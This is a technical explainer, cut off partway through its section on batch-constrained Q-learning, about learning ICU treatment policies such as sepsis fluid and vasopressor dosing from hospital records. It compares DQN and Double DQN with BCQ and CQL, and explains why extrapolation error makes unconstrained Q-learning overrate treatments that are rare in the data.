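# Offline reinforcement learning from intensive-care records: batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning compared with DQN and Double DQN

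## What does it mean to learn treatment from hospital records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and faces a new situation. Over many rounds, it learns which choices bring the most total reward. Researchers developed the best-known methods on games and simulated machines, where a bad choice does little harm and the program can start again. In intensive care, doctors adjust drugs, fluids and ventilators many times a day for patients whose condition keeps changing, and for much of this care nobody knows the best rule. Reinforcement learning seems well suited to such decisions, but the program cannot learn by trial and error on patients because a bad choice can kill. Offline reinforcement learning is the attempt to learn better treatment rules solely from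 hospital records of what clinicians did and what happened next.

Q-learning and its neural-network versions, the deep Q-network (DQN) and Double DQN, were developed for settings in which the program can choose actions and see the results. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) were designed for fixed data, and both keep the learned treatment rule close to what clinicians did. The five methods have most of their steps in common, so a comparison has to start with those steps and the records used for learning.

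### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

Much of this literature goes back to one study of sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues framed this dosing question as a reinforcement learning problem and called their system the AI Clinician.

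The study used 17,083 adult admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. Every patient had signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, meaning that doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a microbiological culture. Whichever came first marked the onset of sepsis. The team divided the records of each admission, from up to 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it, into 4-hour windows. Each patient therefore has at most 18 decision points, and the average was about 14.

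The *state* is the description of the patient in one window. Komorowski's team built it from 48 variables, among them age, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment received. They averaged some measurements over the window, such as heart rate, and summed others, such as urine output. A clustering algorithm then sorted all the windows into 750 groups of similar patients, and each window's group number became its state. Two more states represented death and discharge. Many later studies skip the clustering and feed the measurements directly to a neural network. Both approaches rely on the Markov assumption, which is that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

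The *action* is the treatment given in the window, here the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose. Each drug has five levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The lowest level means none was given, and the other four are the quartiles of the non-zero doses that clinicians gave.

| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, norepinephrine equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
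| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The learner tries to maximize its total *reward*. In the sepsis formulation, the reward is zero until the end of the record, when it is +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. This gives the learner only one number from which to judge up to 18 decisions, and critics asked why the system did not aim at a healthy blood pressure instead. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that treatments which improve such short-term readings can worsen survival, and that survival is what patients care about. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023)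 applied the same approach to ventilator settings. They kept a final reward for survival but added small rewards along the way for changes in a standard severity score.

A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states, actions and rewards. To compare trajectories, the learner adds up the rewards in each, first multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Komorowski's team set γ to 0.99, so in a full 18-window trajectory a final reward of 100 still counts for about 84 at the first decision. Kondrup and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.75. The same final reward then counts for less than 1 at the first decision, so early choices depend almost entirely on the intermediate rewards.

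A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the data, in this case the habits of the Boston clinicians. Nobody wrote that policy down, so researchers estimate it, for instance by counting what share of the patients in a state received each of the 25 actions. The *Q-value* of a state and an action under a policy π is the total discounted reward to expect if the clinician gives that treatment now and follows π afterwards:

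$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{then follow }\pi\Big]$$

On the sepsis scale, Q-values run from −100 to +100, and a high value means that patients in that state who get that treatment tend to live. The best policy is to choose the action with the highest Q-value in every state, so anyone who knows that policy's Q-values can work out the policy.

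The AI Clinician's policy was derived differently from those of the methods compared here. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each treatment led from each state to each other state, treated the resulting table of probabilities as a model of how patients evolve, and solved that model exactly with policy iteration. Later papers sometimes obscure this difference. For example, *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as Q-learning.

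The team also deleted every transition that occurred fewer than five times, so the system could recommend only what clinicians had done with some regularity. In their 2019 reply, they reported that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, at most 5% had received it. Still, the deletion resembles, in a simpler form, the main restriction in BCQ.

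The 4-hour window is also a modeling choice. Komorowski's team acknowledged that it is coarse and described it as a trade-off between the amount of data and the ability to follow sudden changes. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues used 1-hour windows as their baseline because doctors treating sepsis make decisions on a finer time scale than 4 hours. They warned, however, that shorter windows can make the learned policy unstable when data are limited.

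### Q-learning, DQN and Double DQN

Q-learning dispenses with the model of how patients evolve and learns the values straight from individual transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It rests on a condition that the best policy's Q-values must satisfy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, write it as

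$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

In words, a treatment is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing one can do next. Q-learning starts from arbitrary values and pushes them towards this condition one transition at a time:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The bracket holds the *target*, which is the reward plus the discounted maximum value over the actions in the next state s′. The learning rate η sets how far the old value moves towards the target. Suppose a treatment has the value 50, the window brings no reward, and the best of the 25 actions in the patient's next state has the value 60. With γ at 0.99 the target is 59.4, and with η at 0.1 the update raises the value from 50 to 50.94. When the trajectory ends there is no next state, so the target is the final reward, which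 carries the information about survival. Repeated updates pass this information back one window at a time, because each state's values are updated from those of the next state. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

Q-learning's update uses the highest value among all 25 actions, including any that no clinician gave to a similar patient. To estimate the value of the clinicians' own policy, Komorowski's team used almost the same update, but replaced this maximum with the value of the treatment the patient actually received in the next window. That version uses only treatments in the record.

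With 750 states and 25 actions, a table of 18,750 entries can hold every Q-value. With states made of several dozen continuous measurements no table will do, because hardly any two windows are identical. DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the patient's measurements as input and returns one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to shrink the squared difference between its output and a target:

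$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big],\qquad y^{\text{DQN}}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^{-})$$

Two devices keep training stable. The *replay buffer* stores past transitions, from which the algorithm draws random batches. This lets it reuse each experience many times and avoid training on long runs of nearly identical consecutive moments. The *target network*, with parameters θ⁻, is an older copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. Without it, every update to the main network would also shift the target that the network is trained to match.

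DQN inherits a flaw from the maximum. Its Q-values are noisy estimates, and the largest of several noisy estimates is more likely than not one that errs upwards. If ten treatments were equally good, the highest of their ten estimates would still exceed the true value on average. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. This is *maximisation bias*, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proposed Double DQN as a remedy. It splits the maximum into two steps. The main network picks the action and the target network supplies its value:

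$$y^{\text{Double}}=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^{-}\big)$$

Suppose that for three treatments in the next state the main network gives the values 40, 62 and 55, and the target network gives 45, 48 and 58. DQN looks only at the target network, takes its highest value, 58, and with no immediate reward arrives at a target of 57.4. Double DQN lets the main network choose the middle treatment and then reads off the target network's value for it, 48, for a target of 47.5. An estimate that is too high by accident in one network now does less damage unless the other network makes the same mistake. (Kondrup and colleagues describe a scheme in which chance decides which of two networks to update. That is how the older, tabular Double Q-learning worked; Double DQN simply reuses the target network it already has.)

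Double DQN became a standard tool for intensive-care data early on. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes how Raghu and colleagues applied it to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the same grid of 25 actions and a reward at the end of the trajectory. They used the "dueling" variant, which separately estimates how well off the patient is and how much each treatment adds. Lu and colleagues then treated the dueling version as the state of the art and tested its reliability.

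### What "DQN on MIMIC" means

Levine and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reinforcement learning by where the training data comes from. In classic *online* learning, the current policy acts, the learner updates the policy from what just happened, and the updated policy acts again. In *off-policy* learning, the learner may also use experience that other policies gathered, typically earlier versions of the current policy. DQN is off-policy because its replay buffer mixes transitions from all stages of training, while the newest policy keeps adding more. In *offline* learning, which older papers call batch learning, the learner trains on a fixed dataset that some behaviour policy collected once, and the learned policy acts only after training has finished.

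The terms "off-policy" and "offline" are easy to confuse because an off-policy algorithm can run on a fixed dataset. The DQN loss doesn't require newly collected transitions, so a researcher can load hospital records into the replay buffer, switch off the code that acts, and train as usual. "DQN on MIMIC" refers to this setup, in which an algorithm built for interaction is trained on a fixed buffer. A study that compares DQN with CQL on patient records is therefore comparing two offline learners, however DQN's original paper describes the method. Kondrup and colleagues built their CQL model on top of their Double DQN and trained both on the same ventilated patients for 2 million steps, without adding any patients. Lu and colleagues used prioritised replay, which draws the more instructive transitions more often. On a fixed buffer, this changes only how often the network trains on each record.

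An offline learner cannot correct its errors by trying treatments. An online learner that rates a treatment too highly will choose it, observe a disappointing result and lower its value. With fixed records, the treatment stays overrated unless clinicians gave it to similar patients often enough for the data to contradict the estimate. Coverage in the sepsis data is uneven. The 13,666 training admissions, at about 14 windows each, yield about 197,000 windows for 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of about ten per combination. But 20 of the 25 actions include a vasopressor, and only 35% of the patients received one at any point in the 72 hours. Many combinations must therefore be rare or absent, and unconstrained methods misjudge the value of these treatments.

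The algorithm cannot learn about rare treatments by trying them on patients, because that would mean giving some patients a treatment that current estimates rate as inferior, or one picked at random, in order to learn from the result. In the sepsis problem, a random choice among the 25 actions would put a patient with normal blood pressure on the highest vasopressor dose one time in five. Exploration would also require too many patients. Trying every combination of state and action just five times would take 93,750 windows, the entire recorded course of about 6,500 patients, even if patients arrived in every state equally often. More trials would be needed after that, since the values of early treatments depend on a later policy that is still changing.

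Kondrup and colleagues call it inefficient and unethical to let an algorithm learn by experimenting on patients. Lu and colleagues extend this concern to testing a finished policy, because a randomised trial can be prohibitively expensive and unethical. Komorowski's team, by contrast, called for trials with real patients before anyone used their system clinically. They stressed that it had been tested only on past records and was nowhere near ready to direct care. A trial compares a fixed policy with ordinary care, under supervision and with consent, whereas an algorithm learning at the bedside would try out treatments as it went. Until a trial takes place, researchers have to evaluate a policy on the same kind of records it learned from, which has its own difficulties.

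There is a way to use the records that avoids Q-values altogether. *Behaviour cloning* treats the problem as ordinary prediction: given the patient's state, which treatment did the clinician choose? A network π with parameters θ learns to give the recorded choice a high probability by minimising

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)\big]$$

where D is the set of recorded decisions. No reward appears in the formula, so the method learns equally from the care of patients who lived and of patients who died, and it can hope to do little better than the average clinician. Its merit is that it rarely strays into treatments that the data do not cover. That makes it the natural yardstick. If an elaborate method cannot beat imitation, its Q-values have added nothing. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a call to reassess the whole field, complain that a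 notable number of studies leave out such simple baselines.

### The records themselves

Most of the patients in this literature come from three databases. Each one's usefulness for reinforcement learning depends on how well it records trajectories, meaning the patients' condition, treatment and outcomes.

MIMIC-III comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. It covers 38,597 adult patients with 53,423 stays in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, plus several thousand newborns (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Nurses verified the vital signs roughly every hour. The database also holds laboratory results, administered drugs, fluid balances, procedures and clinical notes, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Dates of death after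 discharge come from a federal register, which makes a 90-day survival reward possible. The hospital changed its bedside software during this period, and the old and new systems stored fluid intake so differently that the curators could not merge the two. Lu and colleagues kept only the patients from 2008 onwards, whose treatment records are more detailed.

Johnson's team note that the project could go ahead without individual consent because it had no effect on clinical care. That reason could not apply to an algorithm that learned by trying treatments on patients, since it would affect their care.

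MIMIC-IV is the successor to MIMIC-III and comes from the same hospital. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes 73,181 intensive-care stays from 2008 to 2019. The current version, documented in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), extends to 2022 and holds 94,458 stays by 65,366 people. One module contains bedside records, such as infusions, fluid outputs and charted observations. The other draws on the hospital-wide system and includes an electronic log of administered medicines. The curators replaced the federal death register with Massachusetts state records because they were worried about the register's quality, and they report deaths up to one year after discharge. Both databases cover 2008 to 2012, so a policy trained on MIMIC-III and tested on the whole of MIMIC-IV has not been tested on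 an independent population.

The eICU Collaborative Research Database comes from a service run by Philips, the medical equipment company, through which remote staff help to monitor intensive-care units. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, describe 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients in 335 units at 208 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data does not take part, so eICU provides a separate test.

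That breadth comes with patchier treatment data. Only 152 of the 208 hospitals have any entries in the table of continuous drug infusions, which includes vasopressors, and a separate table lists drug orders that patients may not have received. For the outcome, the patient table records whether the patient left alive. Komorowski's team met the same limits when they tested the AI Clinician on the much larger private archive from which Philips drew the public eICU sample. They had to exclude 331 of its 459 units because of data quality and use survival to hospital discharge instead of 90-day survival. Philips' *eICU Research Institute* page mentions a newer dataset, released in 2023, with patients from 2020 and 2021.

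| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 (Boston) | 1 (the same) | 208 across the US |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 |
| Intensive-care stays | 53,423 (adults) | 94,458 | 200,859 (some in step-down units) |
| Treatment records | Detailed; two incompatible formats for fluids | Detailed; one bedside system | Drug infusions from 152 hospitals |
| Deaths after discharge | Yes | Yes, up to one year | No |

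Although MIMIC-IV is larger and more recent, much of the published evidence still comes from MIMIC-III. Raghu's, Lu's and Kondrup's studies all used it for training, and Luo and colleagues chose it again in 2024 for a case study of more than 17,000 evaluation experiments. Researchers reuse it partly for convenience, since Komorowski's team published their code and database queries. By March 2019, the team could already point to well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset. Reuse makes studies easier to compare, but it also means that seemingly separate results can come from the same few thousand patients, all treated at one hospital before 2013. Wang and colleagues instead trained on 6,660 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, using 2-hour windows over the first 24 hours of the illness.

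## Why do DQN and Double DQN go wrong when they cannot test their choices?

Q-learning, DQN and Double DQN all update a Q-value using the treatment that the current estimates rank highest in the next state, even if clinicians rarely or never gave it to similar patients. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the resulting error in the Q-value *extrapolation error*. It occurs when the learned policy favours state-action pairs that the dataset hardly contains.

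### One update with four doses

Suppose the reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, so a Q-value is roughly the chance of survival. A drug can be given at four dose levels. In the next state of a recorded transition, the clinicians' frequency of choosing each dose and the current Q-value estimates are as follows.

| Dose | Share of cases in which clinicians gave it | Estimated Q-value |
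|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.50 |
| Low | 30% | 0.55 |
| Medium | 8% | 0.40 |
| High | 2% | 0.90 |

The true value of the high dose is 0.20, and the other three estimates are about right. The window has no immediate reward, and γ is 0.99. DQN uses the highest of the four estimates, 0.90 for the high dose, which gives a target of 0.891. Double DQN also selects the high dose using the main network, but takes its value from the target network. If that value is 0.85, the target is 0.842. Among the doses with plenty of data, the low dose is best and would give a target of 0.545. DQN's target is about 0.35 higher than this, and Double DQN reduces the excess by only 0.05.

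This error raises the estimated value of the treatment recorded one window earlier, because that treatment led to a state in which 90% of patients seem to survive. The learned policy also recommends the high dose in that state, which gives a patient about a 20% chance of survival instead of the 55% they could have had.

### Where the wrong value comes from

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related sources, which they call absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

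The simplest case is missing data. If clinicians never gave a treatment in a state, there are no recorded outcomes to correct its Q-value. In a table, the value stays where it started. If that starting value is 0 on the sepsis scale from −100 to +100, and the patients in a state are so sick that every recorded treatment averages −40, the untried treatment has the highest value and the maximum picks it. In a neural network, the value does change, because all states and actions share the same parameters, but only as a side effect of fitting other patients' data. A high dose that did well in mild cases can raise the estimate for severe cases in which nobody tried it.

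Even perfect measurements do not prevent overestimation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt's team took ten equally good actions and fitted a curve to each one's exact true values at a handful of states. A more flexible curve passed through every point but strayed further from the truth between the points. The maximum over the ten curves was higher than the true value at almost every state.

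Model bias arises when there are some data on a treatment but too few. Patients in the same state who get the same treatment can have different outcomes, so the average for a small group can be misleading. Suppose that clinicians gave the high dose to 2 of the 100 patients in a state, and that each had a 20% chance of survival. There is a 4% chance that both survived, which would make the recorded survival rate 100%. Among 750 such states this would happen in about 30, and there the maximum would select the high dose.

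Q-learning has no explicit model of how patients' conditions change, but the dataset acts as one. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values for a substitute environment, in which each outcome is exactly as frequent as in the data. If outcomes were deterministic, one example of each transition would be enough for this environment to match reality. Patients' outcomes always involve chance, so an exact match may require unlimited data.

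Training mismatch can remain even when the data are sufficient. The DQN loss averages over recorded transitions, so in the example the high dose supplies only 2% of the training examples from that state. If the network cannot fit every example perfectly, errors on the high dose add little to the loss. But the learned policy would give that dose to every patient in the state, so it depends entirely on the estimate that training did least to get right. Giving rare examples more weight does not help when a dose has no recorded examples in a state.

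Intensive-care data have these gaps for most pairs of state and action. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from the sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The simulator treats a pair as supported only if clinicians chose that action in that state more than 20 times. Of its 17,825 pairs, 2,238 meet this threshold. That leaves about three supported treatments per state, but Q-learning takes its maximum over all 25.

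The cut-off of 20 is a convention. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a study of children on machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs, also defines support by a minimum count. A higher minimum makes its learned policy more cautious. The study uses this rule because plain fitted Q-iteration, the older batch method on which DQN builds, overestimates the value of out-of-distribution actions.

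### How one error spreads

Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact formula for the error in the tabular case. Let ε(s,a) be the true Q-value of a policy π minus the value computed from the dataset. Let p be the true probability of each next state and p_B its frequency in the data. Then

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'|s,a)-p_{B}(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^{\pi}_{B}(s',a')\Big)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

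The first sum is the local error. It is large where the recorded frequencies are far from the true ones and the possible outcomes differ greatly in value. The second sum is the inherited error, the discounted average of the errors at the next states and actions. A treatment that thousands of patients received can therefore still have a wrong Q-value if it leads to a state where the policy then chooses a treatment with few or no records.

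Bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states, and a discount factor near 1 barely reduces it. If the actions leading to the overrated high dose have the highest estimated value in each state, the excess of 0.35 is still 0.32 ten windows earlier, or 40 hours before the dose. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Kondrup's team chose for ventilation, it would shrink to 0.02. A lower discount factor limits how far the error spreads, but it also makes the learner give little weight to real outcomes that come late.

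Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, and the network will underestimate the value of some unfamiliar treatments as badly as it overestimates others. Taking the maximum over treatments biases the target upward. An underestimated treatment does not affect the target because another treatment has a higher value, while an overestimated one sets it. Because this selection happens at every state and every update, errors that average out to zero produce consistent overestimation.

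The four-dose example shows how quickly an online learner would correct this overestimate. Each time it meets the state, it gives the high dose, because 0.90 is the highest value. If each attempt returns exactly 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.83, then to 0.77, and after seven attempts it is below 0.55, so the learner switches to the low dose. If the learner were treating patients, seven people would have received a much worse treatment before the switch. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimating unfamiliar actions can even be useful online, since it leads the learner to explore where it lacks data. Offline, the estimate stays at 0.90.

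### Maximisation bias is a different fault

Extrapolation error and maximisation bias both make Q-values too high, and papers often describe them together, but they have different causes. Maximisation bias needs only noise, so it appears even when every treatment has data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* shows that if *m* actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (*m*−1)/(*m*+1) on average. With errors of up to 10 points in either direction on the sepsis scale, the average overestimate is 6 points for 4 treatments and about 9 points for 25.

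Extrapolation error occurs when a policy prescribes treatments that the records lack, even if the policy is fixed and its value is estimated without taking a maximum. Ten times as many records from the same clinicians would reduce the noise in the values of common treatments, and with it the maximisation bias. Extrapolation error would remain for treatments those clinicians never give, because the extra records would contain no information about them.

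Extrapolation error is harmful because it is largest for the rarest treatments, so it changes how treatments are ranked. If every value in a state were too high by the same amount, the ranking and the policy would stay the same.

Double DQN reduces maximisation bias to the extent that its two networks make different mistakes. Van Hasselt's team showed this with the fitted curves, where the second estimate of each action came from a different set of sampled states. That set had gaps in different places, and the overestimation nearly disappeared. In Double DQN, the second network is an older copy of the first. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that the two therefore stay correlated and some overestimation persists even online. They instead trained two sets of Q-values on separate batches, and this method overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on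 47 of 57 Atari games.

Their agents gathered their own data, though. On a fixed set of hospital records, both networks learn from the same patients, and neither has an example of a treatment that nobody received. Both estimate its value by extrapolating from the same similar cases, which is why the second network could plausibly give 0.85 where the main network gives 0.90. A fully independent second network can remove the overestimation from the target, but it doesn't correct the choice of treatment. If the second network in the example somehow had the true value of 0.20, the Double DQN target would be 0.198, far below the correct 0.545, because the main network would still pick the high dose.

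In *DeepEN*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to tube feeding, with a system trained on more than 11,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. They note that a dueling Double DQN reduces maximisation bias but does nothing explicit about the mismatch between policy and data, so they add the penalty from CQL. They also remove 13 of the 64 possible combinations of calories, protein and water, which never occur in the data. This excludes treatments nobody received, but not treatments that were given only to patients unlike the one at hand. Without a correction such as the CQL penalty, the learned policy can be dangerous, as with the unsafe ventilator settings that Kondrup's team got from Double DQN.

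### Three experiments on a simulated robot

Fujimoto and colleagues ran three experiments to test how much extrapolation error matters in practice. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm related to DQN for actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a joint. One DDPG network estimates Q-values, and another learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value. The task was to move Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, forward. In each experiment, one agent controlled the robot and a second, "off-policy" agent learned only from the data the first produced.

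In the *final buffer* experiment, the first agent trained for 1 million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, and the researchers stored all its experience. The second agent then learned from this large, varied dataset. Its value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed worse than the first agent.

In the *concurrent* experiment, two agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm, on the same data, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. The two networks started from different random parameters and so overrated different actions. The acting agent corrected its estimates by trying the actions it overrated, which the second agent could not do.

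For the *imitation* experiment, a fully trained agent supplied 1 million transitions of expert behaviour. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to a hospital setting, where the data come from competent clinicians who mostly make sensible decisions. The second agent soon began choosing actions the expert did not take, because the data contained no evidence of how bad they were. Its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn the task.

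The same paper tests this explanation on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. DDPG learned both from just 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour, which covers these small problems well. Poor coverage is what makes the method fail, and learning from fixed data can be harmless when coverage is good.

A robot with continuous actions differs greatly from a choice among 25 doses, since no dataset can contain every possible force. But *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, which chooses from a short list of actions. The passive agent again generally failed to learn from the same data that its active twin learned from successfully. After 100 million steps, halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions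 in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent's network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

Ostrovski's team then tested part of the usual explanation, that the passive agent fails because it bootstraps from its own errors. They gave it the active agent's targets instead. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the root cause is a flexible network extrapolating wrongly from data with gaps. In a further test, they copied a well-trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy only on the original's play. The copy started out playing well but rapidly got worse. More training on the same data also made passive agents worse.

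Two changes helped. When the active agent chose more of its actions at random, the data covered more alternatives and the passive agent's performance came closer to the active agent's. The gap also shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared with an even mix of its own data and the active agent's. The second change isn't available to a clinical learner, which has no data of its own.

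### The case that ordinary methods suffice

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained DQN agents online on 60 Atari games and kept every transition, 50 million for each agent on each game. They then trained new agents on these stored data alone, with no constraint to keep them near the recorded behaviour. In the table, 100% is the score of a fully trained online DQN agent and 0% is the score of random play.

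| Method trained offline | Median score | Games (of 60) in which it beat the online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original version | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with a newer optimiser (Adam) | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the whole spread of possible returns | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM, which trains random mixtures of many Q-estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

In most games, plain DQN thus beat the agent that had produced its data, once it had a better optimiser and five times as many updates. Agarwal's team also questioned the robot experiments because these had tested only DDPG. When they repeated a version of the final buffer experiment with TD3, a successor of DDPG, TD3 clearly outperformed the agent that had gathered the data and did about as well as BCQ. Methods without a constraint can therefore learn from a fixed dataset in at least some settings.

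Results depend heavily on what is in the dataset. Agarwal's buffers hold the whole history of an agent that began by playing at random and ended as an expert, so they contain many good and bad moves. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, kept the Atari games but took 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained DQN agent with some random moves mixed in. They used a single agent because real systems usually run one policy for a fixed period. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly on these data. Even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally performed worse than the noisy agent that had supplied the data. Drops in performance coincided with diverging value estimates, as on the robot.

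Hospital records resemble the second dataset far more than the first, and they are much smaller than either. The sepsis study in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) trains on about 85,000 transitions from 5,000 MIMIC-III patients. Agarwal's buffers are nearly 600 times as large. When Agarwal's team trained on a random 10% of their data, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the online agent on most of the five games they tried. With 1%, or 500,000 transitions, performance collapsed. Komorowski's team trained on about 197,000 windows. Games and patients differ too much for these percentages to carry over exactly, but both clinical datasets are far smaller than the one on which performance collapsed.

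Pooling hospitals would provide more data. If all 200,859 stays in eICU each supplied 18 four-hour windows, they would make 3.6 million transitions, about 7% of one of Agarwal's buffers, though only a fraction of those patients have sepsis. Pooling does less to increase the variety of treatments. Clinicians differ, but none goes through a period of prescribing at random, and treating patients with random actions like those that helped the passive agents in the Atari experiments would be malpractice.

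Agarwal's agents got worse if trained too long, so the team let them play the real game at intervals and used the scores to decide when to stop. This is another advantage that hospitals lack. The team acknowledges that a truly offline method would have to make this decision from the recorded data.

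## How does batch-constrained Q-learning restrict the choice of treatment?

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) modifies Q-learning by considering only the treatments that a patient in a given state is likely to receive, as estimated from the records. It chooses the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ applies this restriction both when it computes its targets and when it recommends a treatment.

Fujimoto and colleagues wanted a learned policy to visit much the same combinations of state and action as the data. The policy should choose actions close to the recorded ones, reach states that the data also cover, and within those limits earn as much reward as possible. Closeness to the recorded actions takes priority, because without it the estimates of future states and rewards can be arbitrarily wrong.

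For a table of Q-values the rule is short. The update is the one from Q-learning, except that the maximum covers only actions that the dataset D contains for the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in D}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Taking the maximum only over treatments recorded in the same state doesn't work when states are made of continuous measurements, because nearly every state would have exactly one recorded treatment and there would be no others to compare it with. BCQ therefore needs a model of what clinicians tend to do for similar patients.

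### The original version, for continuous actions

The first neural-network version of BCQ controlled simulated robots, whose joints can receive any force within a range. It models the data with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data. Given a state, the autoencoder generates actions that the recorded agent might plausibly have taken. BCQ samples ten of these actions, adjusts each one slightly with a second network to raise its Q-value, and picks the adjusted action with the highest Q-value.

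The target comes from a pair of Q-networks. For each proposed action a_i, BCQ mixes the lower and the higher of the two estimates, with a weight λ of 0.75 on the lower:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{i}\Big[\lambda\min_{j=1,2}Q_{j}(s',a_i)+(1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2}Q_{j}(s',a_i)\Big]$$

The two networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the mixture lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. Suppose they estimate 0.90 and 0.30 for an unfamiliar action and 0.55 and 0.53 for a common one. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, the mixture gives 0.45 for the unfamiliar action and 0.535 for the common one, so the target uses the common action's value.

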